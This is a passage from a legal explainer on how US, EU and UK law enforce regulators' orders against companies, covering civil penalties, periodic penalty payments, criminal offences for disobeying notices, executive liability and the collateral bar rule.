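A company that waits also risks an expensive trial, and the FCC can raise the underlying facts in later proceedings, although the company may dispute them again. AT&T and Verizon also argued that an unanswered order would damage their reputations, and that no company wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator". The Court did not consider these pressures strong enough to violate the right to a jury, but they may well persuade some companies to pay, particularly when the penalty is small.

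According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), more companies may refuse to pay, which would give the Justice Department more control over whether penalties are collected. The department might decline a case because it lacks staff, doubts the evidence or has other priorities. At least eleven other federal statutes have similar procedures, according to a legal brief in the case. Under one of them, if a hydropower company does not pay a penalty within 60 days, the energy regulator can take the company to court for a fresh decision on the facts and the law.

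In effect, the FCC may set a penalty quickly because the penalty has so little force. Congress could copy this design, or let companies choose between an agency hearing and a federal court. It could also let an agency file its own suits, which would stop the Justice Department from blocking a case, but the agency would still have to persuade a jury.

### What counts as criminal in Europe

European courts give much less weight than American ones to the label a legislature gives a penalty. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial to anyone facing a criminal charge. The European Court of Human Rights decides for itself which charges are criminal, because governments could otherwise escape the guarantee by renaming their offences.

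Its test comes from *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), in which several Dutch soldiers challenged punishments that the army classed as disciplinary. The Court considers three criteria:

1. How national law classifies the offence. A criminal label is decisive, but any other label is only a starting point.
2. The nature of the offence, including whether the rule applies to people generally and whether the penalty is meant to punish and deter.
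3. How severe a penalty the accused could face.

Either of the last two criteria can be enough. The Court found that soldiers facing months of confinement in a disciplinary unit had been charged with a criminal offence, but that a soldier facing two days' arrest had not. Even a small penalty can be criminal, though. In 1984 the Court treated a 60-mark fine for careless driving in Germany as criminal because the rule applied to all road users and the fine was meant to punish and deter. Under this approach, the $9 million penalty on the energy supplier would probably be criminal whatever the statute called it.

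A regulator may still impose such a penalty. The Italian competition authority fined the pharmaceutical company Menarini €6 million for fixing prices and sharing the market for diabetes tests. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the Strasbourg court held that the fine was criminal in nature, but ruled 6–1 that Italy had not violated the company's right to a fair trial. An authority that is not a court may punish a company if the company can then take the case to a court with "full jurisdiction", meaning one that can examine every relevant question of fact and law and overturn the decision. The majority found that the Italian courts had done this, but the dissenting judge thought their review had been too limited.

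The Strasbourg court accepts weaker safeguards for such fines than for the traditional core of criminal law. Its approach is closer to Mann's proposal than anything in American law, because the court recognizes that the fines punish and then considers which safeguards are suitable. However, European companies do not get a jury, and the regulator still investigates, decides the case and sets the fine.

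*Menarini* and *FCC v. AT&T* both allow a regulator to decide first, provided a court can later decide the case afresh. They differ in who has to go to court. The American government must sue AT&T to collect the penalty. A company fined by the European Commission must challenge the decision itself, or the fine stands. Even if it does, the fine remains payable unless a court suspends it, though the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment while the case continues.

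### When European authorities can punish a company twice

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits trying or punishing anyone twice in criminal proceedings for the same offence. EU judges use the *Engel* criteria to decide what counts as criminal, so the rule can cover fines from two regulators even if neither fine would be criminal in the United States.

The EU's Court of Justice explained the rule in two cases on 22 March 2022. In the first, Belgium's postal regulator had fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million because its discounts treated some customers unfairly. A Belgian court later annulled that fine, but by then the competition authority had fined bpost about €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position through the same discount system.

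The Court held that the rule applies when the facts are the same, even if the two authorities enforce different laws. But a second penalty can be justified if those laws serve different legitimate aims. Companies must be able to predict from clear rules that they could face both penalties. The authorities must also coordinate their cases, bring them close together in time and make sure the combined penalties are no harsher than the offence deserves. The Belgian court had to decide whether the authorities had met these conditions.

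The second case concerned the sugar producers Nordzucker and Südzucker. Germany's competition authority had punished a sugar cartel, fining Südzucker €195.5 million. Austria's authority then brought its own case, relying partly on a telephone call about the Austrian market that the German decision had also mentioned. The Court held that Austria could not punish the companies again if Germany had already penalised the cartel's effects or aims in Austria, but could proceed if the German decision covered only the German market. The justification available in bpost's case did not apply, because both competition authorities were enforcing the same EU prohibition for the same purpose.

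The bankers in *Hudson* would have had a serious argument under these rules. They might still have lost, since regulating banks and punishing fraud are different aims. But the Court would have asked why the prosecution came three years after the settlement and whether the authorities had coordinated.

### How Microsoft's daily penalty reached €899 million

The European Commission can fine a company to punish what it has done, and can also set a periodic penalty payment, the European form of coercive fine. It can start one without going to court. Under EU competition law, it first sets a deadline and a daily rate of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover, and later decides how much the company owes. If the company has complied by then, the Commission may charge less than the rate it threatened.

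Its long dispute with Microsoft began with an ordinary fine and an order:

1. In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft about €497 million for abusing its dominant position. It also ordered the company to give competitors the technical information they needed to make their server software work with Windows, on reasonable terms.
2. In November 2005 the Commission decided that Microsoft had not complied. It threatened a penalty of up to €2 million a day from 15 December.
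3. In July 2006 it charged Microsoft €280.5 million for supplying incomplete information. This was €1.5 million a day for 187 days. It also raised the maximum for further delay to €3 million a day.
4. In February 2008 it charged Microsoft another €899 million, this time for asking unreasonable prices for the information between 21 June 2006 and 21 October 2007.
5. In June 2012 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, reduced the €899 million to €860 million.

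The €899 million covered 488 days, so the average rate was:

€899 million ÷ 488 ≈ €1.84 million a day

Microsoft originally asked competitors for 2.98% of their product revenue in return for the information. In May 2007 it cut the rate to 0.5% for sales in Europe, and on 22 October 2007 it replaced the percentage with a single payment of €10,000. The daily penalty stopped at that point.

Microsoft objected that the Commission had never told it what price would be reasonable. The General Court replied that the company had enough guidance to work this out, including pricing principles it had accepted. The court still reduced the penalty by €39 million because the Commission, in a 2005 letter, had allowed Microsoft to keep some restrictions on open-source developers until the courts ruled on the 2004 decision.

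After the reduction, Microsoft owed about €1.14 billion in periodic penalties, more than twice the original fine. An American judge who wanted to fine Microsoft daily until its prices were "reasonable" would have faced a serious objection under *Bagwell*, because deciding when the company had complied required a long dispute about evidence. In Europe, the Commission wrote the order, judged whether Microsoft had obeyed it and set the penalty. The company's main protection was the court's power to change the amount afterwards.

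### Ceilings under the EU's digital laws

The EU's newer laws on technology companies combine fines and daily payments in the same way. The Digital Services Act regulates how online services handle illegal content and other risks, and the Commission supervises the largest platforms and search engines' compliance with it. The Digital Markets Act restricts how "gatekeepers", such as companies that control major app stores, treat businesses and users. The AI Act has separate fines.

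Both digital laws cap their penalties at percentages of worldwide turnover. The sums in brackets are for a company with an annual turnover of €73 billion, or €200 million a day.

| Sanction | Digital Services Act | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for a breach | 6% of annual turnover (€4.38 billion) | 10% of annual turnover (€7.3 billion) |
| Fine for a similar breach within eight years | No higher ceiling | 20% of annual turnover (€14.6 billion) |
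| Fine for supplying incorrect information | 1% of annual turnover (€730 million) | 1% of annual turnover (€730 million) |
| Periodic penalty payment | 5% of average daily turnover (€10 million a day) | 5% of average daily turnover (€10 million a day) |

The Digital Markets Act sets a higher maximum fine for a gatekeeper that commits the same or a similar breach again in the same service.

The daily payments are large, but they add up slowly relative to a company's turnover. A company that refused to comply for a full year would owe 5% of its annual turnover at the maximum rate. The payments would take 438 days to reach the Digital Services Act's ceiling for a single fine, and two years to reach the basic ceiling under the Digital Markets Act. The rate does not double as Twitter's did, but the Commission can impose a fine on top of the daily payments.

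In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million under the Digital Markets Act over its anti-steering rules, which were like those in the Epic case. It gave Apple 60 days to remove the restrictions or risk periodic penalty payments. Apple announced new terms for developers in late June, as the deadline arrived.

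## Making it a crime to disobey a regulator

A company that defies the FTC or the European Commission may owe a great deal of money, but it has not committed a crime. Under other statutes, disobeying the regulator is itself an offence, even if no court has ordered the company to comply.

This matters most in an emergency. Suppose a safety inspector finds toxic gas leaking from a production line at a chemical plant. Under the main American workplace safety statute, the inspector can warn the employer and the workers, but only a federal judge can order the line to close. In Britain, the inspector can order it closed immediately, and disobeying that order is a crime.

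American mining law is closer to the British approach. Federal inspectors can order miners out of a dangerous part of a mine, and an operator that knowingly disobeys faces a criminal fine of up to $250,000, up to a year in prison, or both for a first offence. Defying some export-control orders is also a crime, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would create a similar offence for frontier developers.

### Safety notices in Britain

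The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, enforces the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Its inspectors serve two kinds of notice. An improvement notice gives an employer who is breaking safety law at least 21 days to comply. A prohibition notice stops an activity that the inspector believes carries a risk of serious personal injury, even if the company has broken no law.

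At the chemical plant, the inspector would serve a prohibition notice. The case could then go through these stages:

1. The inspector serves the notice on whoever controls the activity. This may be an employee who is only following instructions, in which case HSE's *Types of notice* advises inspectors to contact the employer and consider serving both.
2. The company has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal. An appeal suspends an improvement notice, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal directs otherwise. Gateley's *Served with a prohibition notice* warns that a company can therefore face prosecution for breaching a notice while it is still appealing against it.
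3. If the company disobeys, HSE decides whether to prosecute. When a notice sets a deadline and the company misses it without asking for more time, inspectors should ordinarily consider prosecution, according to HSE's *Drafting notices*.
4. If the Crown Court, which tries serious cases, convicts the company, it can impose an unlimited fine. A guilty individual can also go to prison for up to two years, as Local Government Lawyer explains. The court can order the offender to fix the problem, and disobeying that order is another offence.

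A tribunal can cancel a notice based on evidence the inspector never had. In 2013 an inspector barred Chevron from using corroded stairways to the helideck of a North Sea installation. Chevron later had the metal tested and found it was strong enough. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the tribunal could rely on those tests. But a company must obey a prohibition notice until a tribunal cancels it.

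Companies can more easily delay complying with improvement notices. HSE's *Notice of appeal* says inspectors can ask the tribunal to put an appeal on hold while a related prosecution goes ahead. The improvement notice stays suspended in the meantime, so the company could leave the problem unfixed for months.

Prosecutors do not have to prove the company meant to disobey. The Act requires intent for some offences, such as making a false entry in a register, but not for contravening a notice. In 1983 the High Court held that an upholstery company had no defence even if it had done everything reasonably practicable to comply with an improvement notice.

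For the same reason, it matters less who at the company was responsible. If the offence required intent, an English company could argue that a shift manager who restarted the line was not a senior manager. Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a senior manager as anyone with a significant role in managing the organisation's activities or deciding how to manage them. But the company contravenes the notice if the line runs, whoever restarted it.

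In 2024–25, HSE issued over 4,400 notices, about 1,200 of which stopped work. It completed 246 prosecutions with a 96% conviction rate, and courts imposed over £33 million in fines, or roughly £140,000 per conviction. HSE presented similar figures in July 2026, with 250 prosecutions, an 88% conviction rate and £34.5 million in fines, according to Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026).

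Those prosecutions cover every kind of safety offence, so at most about one notice in 18 leads to a charge of disobeying it, and probably far fewer. This could be because most companies obey their notices, or because HSE seldom prosecutes those that don't.

HSE can also prosecute a company for the dangerous conditions that led to a notice. Nofax Enterprises received nine notices for one site, including five prohibition notices. In March 2025 it pleaded guilty to breaching its general safety duties to workers and others, and the court ordered it to pay £88,812.68, HSE reported. Courts have also punished companies for ignoring notices. One fined Glamping Cocoon, which makes camping pods, and its director a total of £32,640, according to WorkNest.

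### Disobeying Ofcom

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which applies to social media platforms, search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom takes longer than a safety inspector to reach a binding order because it first investigates, sends the company a provisional notice of the suspected breach and considers the reply. It can then issue a "confirmation decision", which may fine the company and require it to take particular steps by a deadline.

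Failing to take those steps is a crime only if they concern certain subjects. Under section 138, these include protecting children from harmful content such as pornography, and dealing with child sexual abuse material. Parliament added intimate images with effect from 29 June 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces the new offence, which a company commits if it fails "without reasonable excuse" to carry out a requirement about such images. Each offence carries a maximum penalty of an unlimited fine and two years in prison.

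Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) explains that the same 2026 legislation requires platforms to take down a reported intimate image within 48 hours. Missing that deadline is not itself an offence under section 138. If a platform leaves an image up for a week, Ofcom can fine it and can also order it to repair its takedown system by, say, 1 March. The platform commits the offence if it misses the March deadline without a reasonable excuse.

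The Act does not yet cover an AI chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it does not generate pornography. Osborne Clarke points out that ministers can now extend the Act to AI services, so a chatbot's developer could eventually commit a crime by defying some Ofcom decisions.

Ofcom must choose between sanctions for defiance. Under section 200 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, prosecutors cannot charge a company under section 138 if, for the same failure, Ofcom has already issued a penalty notice or a court has restricted the service or blocked access to it. A fine imposed in the confirmation decision for the original breach does not prevent a prosecution for disobeying that decision. A rule like section 200 in the United States might have protected the bankers in *Hudson*, who paid civil penalties and then faced criminal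 charges over the same loans.

The choice is difficult because many of the companies that Ofcom has fined are overseas. By October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines totalling over £7 million on 11 providers, but only two providers had paid, contributing £135,000 between them. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety said that some companies had structured themselves to avoid enforcement (Griffiths, 2026). He asked for wider powers to disrupt their business, including when they refuse to pay a fine, and did not mention any prosecutions.

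Blocking a website does not require its owner's cooperation, so it may work against a company with no staff or assets in Britain. A criminal conviction would achieve much less against such a company, so the offence is most useful against large companies with British offices. Griffiths expects these companies to be more likely to pay their fines anyway.

### How these offences compare with criminal contempt

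Prosecutors must prove all three offences in this table beyond reasonable doubt, but the offences differ in other respects.

| | US criminal contempt | Breach of a British safety notice | Breach of certain Ofcom decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the order | A court | An inspector | Ofcom, after an investigation |
| Mental state | Wilfulness | No intent required | No intent specified |
| Excuse for not complying | May show the breach was not wilful | No general defence | Reasonable excuse |
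| Usual prosecutor | Justice Department, or a lawyer the court appoints | HSE in England and Wales, public prosecutors in Scotland | Ofcom or public prosecutors |
| Longest prison term | No statutory maximum | Two years | Two years |

Making disobedience a crime removes the wait for an injunction, but it does not speed up the trial, and a prosecution that begins months after a gas leak cannot stop the leak. In an emergency, the offence helps only if the company obeys because it fears prosecution. Ofcom's process is slow even before a trial. Its *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* compares its formal investigations to criminal court cases and notes that other methods often prevent harm more quickly.

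The Online Safety Act does not define a reasonable excuse. A platform that missed Ofcom's deadline because of a serious technical failure would have a better argument than one that thought the work too expensive. For offences involving Ofcom's demands for information, the Act says that once a defendant produces enough evidence of a defence, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Act has no equivalent provision for section 138, so the courts may have to decide who must prove what.

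An employer who cannot meet the deadline in an improvement notice has to ask for an extension or appeal, because inability to comply is not a general defence at trial. The offence of disobeying a notice is therefore stricter than American civil contempt, which excuses a company that proves it cannot comply.

British regulators also have more control over prosecutions than American ones. HSE can prosecute its own cases in England and Wales, which makes its threats more credible but also lets one body write the order, decide that the company broke it and bring the charge. In Scotland, the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* gives safety enforcers no power to start a prosecution, so they must refer cases to public prosecutors.

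### When an order to a company binds its officers

Regulators and courts usually address orders to companies, but only people can carry them out. In *Wilson v. United States* (1911), a grand jury ordered the United Wireless Telegraph Company to produce books containing copies of its president's letters. The president, Christopher Wilson, had the books but refused to hand them over because they might incriminate him. A judge jailed him for contempt until he complied.

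The Supreme Court upheld the decision, reasoning that an order to a corporation is in effect an order to the people responsible for running it. Officers who know about the order are guilty of disobedience if they prevent the company from complying or fail to do what they can to make it comply.

An officer is therefore in contempt only if they knew of the order and had some power to carry it out. Suppose a court orders the chemical company to preserve its safety records. The head of records would be in contempt if she read the order and let an automatic deletion programme keep running, but the head of sales would not be, even if he had read it too, because he has no control over the records.

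Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure similarly extends injunctions against a company to officers and employees who have notice of them. When the company disobeys, these people are guilty only if they disobeyed the order themselves or helped someone else to do so.

*Wilson* and Rule 65 concern court orders. If a company ignores a regulator's order, its executives' criminal liability depends on the statute. Prosecutors have a stronger case if they can show that a particular executive saw the order. HSE's *Service of notices* therefore tells inspectors to bring a notice to the attention of a senior manager or director if the company has a history of non-compliance or if complying will take extensive resources.

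### Managers who fail to prevent an offence

American food and drug law can make a manager guilty without proof that they knew about the violation. The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 874 stores and about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. When they returned two months later, conditions had improved, but they still found signs of rodents.

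Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and argued that he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by 6 votes to 3. Prosecutors had to prove that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he intended the violation. A manager who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence, and once he produces evidence of this, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The dissenting justices thought the judge should have told the jury that it could convict Park only if it found him negligent.

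Lawyers call this rule the responsible-officer doctrine. Officers convicted under it can go to prison. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, who ran an egg company whose products had caused a salmonella outbreak. Prosecutors had found no evidence that either man knew the eggs were contaminated, although the company had a poor safety record.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine is less useful to prosecutors when Congress has made it a crime to disobey an order knowingly or wilfully, because they must normally prove the executive's own knowledge or wilfulness. Under such a statute, Park's position at Acme would have been evidence of what he knew, but not enough to convict him.

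British statutes generally require some fault by the executive. An officer is guilty along with the company if the company's offence happened with the officer's consent or connivance, or because of the officer's neglect. The Health and Safety at Work Act and the Online Safety Act both use this formula. The Online Safety Act also applies it to officers of foreign companies.

At the chemical plant, an operations director who approves restarting the line has consented to the offence. A chief executive who learns of the plan and lets it go ahead has connived at the offence. A safety director who reads the notice but never checks whether the line has stopped may be guilty of neglect. In 2007 the Court of Appeal held that an officer can be guilty of neglect without knowing the relevant facts, if the circumstances should have prompted the officer to find out.

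Britain's new intimate-image offence applies to whoever receives Ofcom's decision, which is usually the company. To convict an executive, prosecutors would normally have to prove that the company committed the offence, and then prove the executive's consent, connivance or neglect. The government nevertheless presented the offence as a threat to technology executives. UKTN's *Tech executives to be criminally liable for non-compliance with Ofcom* (2026) quotes the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, saying that senior executives "could be criminally liable" if their companies fail to act when Ofcom requires it.

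The *Online Safety Act 2023* has a stricter rule about information. Ofcom can make a company name a senior manager who is responsible for answering its demands for information. Under section 110, that manager commits an offence by failing to take all reasonable steps to stop the company from withholding, falsifying or destroying information. Managers have a defence if they did not know that the company had named them.

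An earlier version of the bill limited individual liability to these information offences, according to Global Partners Digital (2023). City AM's *Tech bosses behind bars?* reports that rebel MPs wanted to jail executives for up to two years if they consented to, connived at or negligently caused any breach of the safety duties. Parliament chose a narrower approach, under which executives usually risk prison over safety failures only if their company defies an Ofcom decision. Ireland had already adopted the consent, connivance or neglect standard for online services in 2022, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Online Safety Bill to have more teeth*.

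### Should executives face prison?

The main argument for personal liability is that a company pays its fines with shareholders' money. If the company earns more by disobeying than it pays in fines, the executive who chose to disobey may get a bonus. A company can raise an executive's salary to cover a personal fine, but nobody else can serve the executive's prison sentence. An English court can also ban a convicted director from running companies for up to 15 years.

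Child-safety campaigners similarly argued that jail would influence social media companies more than fines would. City AM reports that the rebel MPs also claimed that personal liability had improved companies' behaviour in workplace safety and financial services. City AM itself thought executives were very unlikely to go to jail and warned of risks to investment in Britain's digital economy.

Critics fear that the threat of prison will make executives too cautious. If the chief executive of a social media company could go to jail for failing to keep children safe, she might delete lawful posts or close the service in Britain. This problem is serious when the duty is vague, but less so when a regulator has ordered the company to repair a particular takedown system by a particular date, because a cautious executive will repair it. If the order is mistaken, though, fear of prison may make her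 obey it instead of appealing.

Large companies create a different problem, because they divide responsibility among many employees. The legal department may read an order, engineers may run the product and a committee may control the budget, so no one person has both the knowledge and the power needed for a conviction. Prosecutors can more easily convict the director of a small company who does all three.

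Naming a responsible manager in advance helps, but the company might choose a scapegoat, such as a compliance manager who has no budget to fix anything. The Online Safety Act reduces this risk by requiring the person to have a significant role in managing the company's compliance or deciding how to manage it. The manager also only has to take reasonable steps, so if the board refused her requests for money, she could show that she had tried.

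These objections are weakest when an executive knows about a specific order, has the power to carry it out and chooses not to. Imprisoning that executive is much easier to justify than imprisoning someone like Park, who knew about the rodents but had told others to deal with them. A jury may still struggle to tell the two cases apart if the executive claims to have delegated the work.

Even a strong case may never reach court if the defendant is abroad. Henrietta Ronson, a criminal lawyer quoted in New Law Journal's *Making tech execs criminally liable* (2026), expected the intimate-image offence to make platforms comply faster, but pointed out that many of the people who make the relevant decisions are outside the UK.

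## Whether a company may disobey an order it thinks unlawful

A company that obeys a mistaken order may lose money that nobody will repay, so it has a reason to ignore the order and prove the mistake later. American courts rarely allow this when a judge issued the order. Under the collateral bar rule, someone accused of disobeying an order generally cannot defend themselves by arguing that the order was wrong. They should have made that argument to the judge or an appeals court, and obeyed in the meantime.

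The rules on disobeying regulators' orders vary more, because each statute sets its own procedure for challenging them. For example, a phone company may lawfully leave an FCC penalty order unpaid and wait for a trial, but a British employer must obey a prohibition notice while it appeals.

### Obey first, appeal later

The miners' union whose $3.5 million fine the Supreme Court reduced in 1947 had a serious argument that the injunction against its strike was illegal. A 1932 statute, the Norris-LaGuardia Act, had taken away most of the federal courts' power to issue injunctions in labour disputes. In *United States v. United Mine Workers*, the Court decided that the Act did not apply when the government was the employer. It added that the union would have been guilty of criminal contempt even if the Act had applied, because the judge could forbid a strike while he decided whether he had jurisdiction.

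The Court treated civil contempt differently. If an appeals court finds that the judge should not have issued an injunction, the party that won it loses any right to compensation for the disobedience. At least one federal appeals court has applied the same reasoning to coercive fines. A company that defies an injunction and then wins its appeal may therefore escape the civil sanctions but not a criminal conviction.

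The collateral bar rule produced a much harsher result in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). On 10 April 1963, an Alabama state judge, without hearing from the civil rights protesters, banned them from marching without a permit. The injunction repeated the terms of a city ordinance. Birmingham's public safety commissioner, Eugene "Bull" Connor, had already refused one request for a permit and threatened to send the applicant to jail. Martin Luther King Jr. and other ministers held marches on Good Friday and Easter Sunday anyway. Eight of them received five days in jail and a $50 fine each.

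The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by 5 votes to 4. The majority accepted that the ordinance and the injunction both raised substantial constitutional questions. But it reasoned that nobody may judge his own case, however righteous his motives, and the ministers had not asked the judge to lift the injunction in the two days before the first march.

Chief Justice Warren pointed out in dissent that people may challenge a statute by breaking it and defending themselves at trial. He did not see why a city could take away that defence by having a judge copy the statute into an injunction. For example, Alabama convicted Fred Shuttlesworth, one of the eight ministers, both of contempt for defying the injunction and of breaking the ordinance itself by marching on Good Friday. In 1969 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction under the ordinance because the ordinance was unconstitutional,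 but his contempt conviction stood.

The rule is easier to defend when it applies to a large company, whose lawyers can file a motion within hours. The ministers also had a reason not to wait, since a Good Friday protest loses much of its meaning a month later. A company can usually resume its sales if it wins, although it may never recover what it lost in the meantime.

### Narrow exceptions

A court that plainly has no jurisdiction cannot punish disobedience of its order. In 1962 the Supreme Court overturned the contempt conviction of Green, a union lawyer, because an Ohio court had refused to hear his argument that only federal authorities could deal with the dispute. Unlike the ministers in Birmingham, Green had promptly asked the court to withdraw its order. The exception for lack of jurisdiction seldom helps, because under *United Mine Workers* a court may issue binding orders while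 it considers a genuine question about its own jurisdiction.

*Walker* also suggested that people might be free to disobey a "transparently invalid" order, meaning one that nobody could seriously defend. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defenses*, a section of an archived manual for prosecutors, calls this only a possible exception, but a newspaper company has used it successfully. In 1985 a federal judge barred the Providence Journal from publishing information from FBI wiretaps of a dead mob boss. The newspaper published it anyway, and the judge fined the company $100,000. A federal appeals court overturned the contempt finding because the ban on publishing news was clearly unconstitutional. The full court later added that a newspaper in that position should first ask an appeals court for an emergency ruling, and may publish if it cannot get one in time.

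The third possible exception is for people who have no real chance of review. The Court said in *Walker* that the case would have been different if the ministers had challenged the injunction in the Alabama courts and those courts had delayed or frustrated their claims. A company that intends to rely on any of these exceptions should therefore ask a court for relief before it disobeys, even if it expects to lose.

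### Penalties too heavy to risk

The collateral bar rule assumes that a company can challenge an order without breaking it. Some statutes provide no way to do that, and a company that disobeys an order may face ruinous penalties if the order turns out to be lawful.

The Supreme Court confronted this problem in *Ex parte Young* (1908). Minnesota had cut railway rates, and under one of its new laws an employee who overcharged passengers could go to prison for up to five years. A railway could hardly ask its staff to take that risk to find out whether the rates were lawful. The Court held that penalties violate the Constitution if they are so severe that they frighten companies out of going to court, because the effect is the same as forbidding them to go. (The case reached the Court because Minnesota's attorney general, Edward Young, had himself disobeyed a federal injunction against enforcing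 the rates.)

Later decisions limited the principle. Even an enormous fine may be constitutional if a company can avoid it by showing it had reasonable grounds for its challenge, and some courts have considered a judge's discretion over the penalty sufficient.

In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), a Wyoming mining company refused to post the names of two union officials whom its miners had chosen to represent them on safety matters. It faced penalties of up to $5,000 a day and wanted a court to decide immediately whether it had to comply. The Supreme Court held that the company had to use the mining statute's procedure, going first to a review commission and then to an appeals court. The company could not rely on *Young*, because it would not have to pay any penalty until the commission and the appeals court had reviewed the case.

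### General Electric and the clean-up orders

General Electric (GE) brought a larger challenge to the federal law on hazardous waste, usually called Superfund. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order a company to clean up a polluted site if there may be an imminent and substantial danger to health or the environment. Tatel (2010), in *General Electric Company v. Jackson*, the opinion of the federal appeals court in Washington, sets out what can happen next:

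1. The company can do the work and then ask the EPA to reimburse it. If the agency refuses, the company can sue on the grounds that it was not responsible for the pollution or that the agency chose an unreasonable clean-up.
2. The company can refuse. The EPA may then sue to enforce the order, or clean the site itself and sue for the cost.

The company cannot ask a court to review the order before one of these lawsuits begins. If it refuses to comply and loses in court, it may owe fines of up to $37,500 a day for as long as six years, a total of about $82 million. If the EPA has done the clean-up itself, the company may also owe punitive damages of up to three times the cost. For a $20 million clean-up, it could owe $60 million in damages on top of the $20 million.

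GE had received at least 68 of these orders. It argued that the threatened penalties left it no real choice but to obey, which meant spending money before any court had heard its side.

The appeals court disagreed. A company that refuses gets a hearing before it spends anything, because the EPA has to sue. The judge decides afresh whether the company is responsible for the pollution, though the company must prove that it is not. Even if the order was proper, the judge can impose punitive damages only if the company refused "without sufficient cause", and fines only if the refusal was also wilful. Even then, the judge can impose neither. The court considered these protections similar to the good-faith defences that had satisfied the Supreme Court in earlier cases.

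GE also complained that merely receiving an order lowered its share price, damaged its brand and raised its borrowing costs. The court held that the Constitution does not require a hearing before the government does something that makes investors think less of a company.

Both sides used compliance figures to support their case. GE's expert found 75 refusals among the 1,638 most recent recipients of orders, or 4.6%. GE's supporters thought the low rate showed coercion, but the appeals court suggested that recipients might have complied because they believed the orders were correct and would survive review. In *Giving PRPs Their Due*, Fowler (2011), who represented GE, counted more than 1,700 orders to roughly 5,400 parties over three decades. Recipients had challenged only a handful in court, which Fowler blamed on the statute. The figures cannot settle the dispute, because companies comply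 both when they are frightened and when they think they would lose. The share of contested orders that judges overturn would be more informative, but companies have contested too few to draw much from it.

The Supreme Court declined to hear GE's appeal in June 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's *General Electric Co. v. Jackson*. GE then supported an Idaho couple, the Sacketts, in a similar case. The EPA considered the land where they were building a house to be protected wetland and had ordered them to remove fill from it. They risked penalties of up to $75,000 a day while they waited for the agency to sue. GE argued in its brief, published by Hollingsworth LLP (2020), that an opportunity to defy an order is not due process.

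In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Court unanimously allowed the couple to sue immediately. It relied on the general statute on agency procedure and did not decide the constitutional question. The decision therefore did little to help GE, because the Sacketts' case fell under the Clean Water Act, which does not expressly bar early review as Superfund does.

### Whether a criminal court must consider the order's validity

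If disobeying an order is a crime, Congress can sometimes prevent a company from arguing at its trial that the order was unlawful.

During the Second World War, the federal government capped the price of wholesale beef but not the price of cattle. *Yakus and the Administrative State* (Greve, 2019) describes how small meat dealers' costs rose while they could not raise their prices. Albert Yakus, the president of a Boston-area meat company, sold beef above the limit and received six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. He and another dealer wanted to prove that even an efficient wholesaler would lose money at the official prices.

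Under the price control statute, they could make that argument only by filing a protest with the price administrator within sixty days and then going to a special court. Neither had done so. In 1944 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by 6 votes to 3. It held that Congress could require people to challenge a regulation in one court and have them tried for breaking it in another, as long as they had an adequate opportunity to challenge it. The Court also reasoned that the dealers did not have to choose between ruin and prison while a challenge was pending, because nobody had to sell beef, but selling beef was the dealers' business.

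The Court left open what would happen if a regulation was invalid on its face, or if someone was convicted while still diligently challenging it. Later in 1944, Congress dealt with much of this by allowing a criminal court to pause a case while the defendant contested the regulation in good faith before the special court.

Later decisions made it harder to exclude the argument. In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), prosecutors charged a demolition company with breaking an asbestos rule. The Clean Air Act barred defendants from challenging an "emission standard" at a criminal trial. The Court held that the company could still argue that the rule was not an emission standard. It accepted that argument because the rule told contractors how to work but did not limit their emissions. Justice Powell doubted that Congress could constitutionally give companies only thirty days to challenge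 such a rule.

In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), two men were charged with returning to the United States after deportation. The immigration judge at their deportation hearing had not properly explained their rights, so they had given up their appeals without understanding what they were losing. The Court held that prosecutors cannot use an agency's order to prove a crime if the defendant never had a meaningful chance of judicial review. The Court described *Yakus* as a wartime decision that depended on review being available elsewhere.

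A 2025 decision, *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, also favours defendants. Unless Congress has expressly said otherwise, a court in a civil enforcement case may decide for itself whether an agency interpreted a statute correctly, even if the defendant never sought review through the usual procedure. The case concerned a general ruling about fax advertising. A company that ignored an order addressed to it by name, and let the deadline for review pass, would have a weaker claim.

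### The smoker on the Brighton train

English courts start from the opposite presumption. On 5 November 1994, Peter Boddington smoked on a train to Brighton after the rail company had banned smoking throughout its trains, and he was fined £10. He argued that the company had power only to regulate smoking, not to ban it completely.

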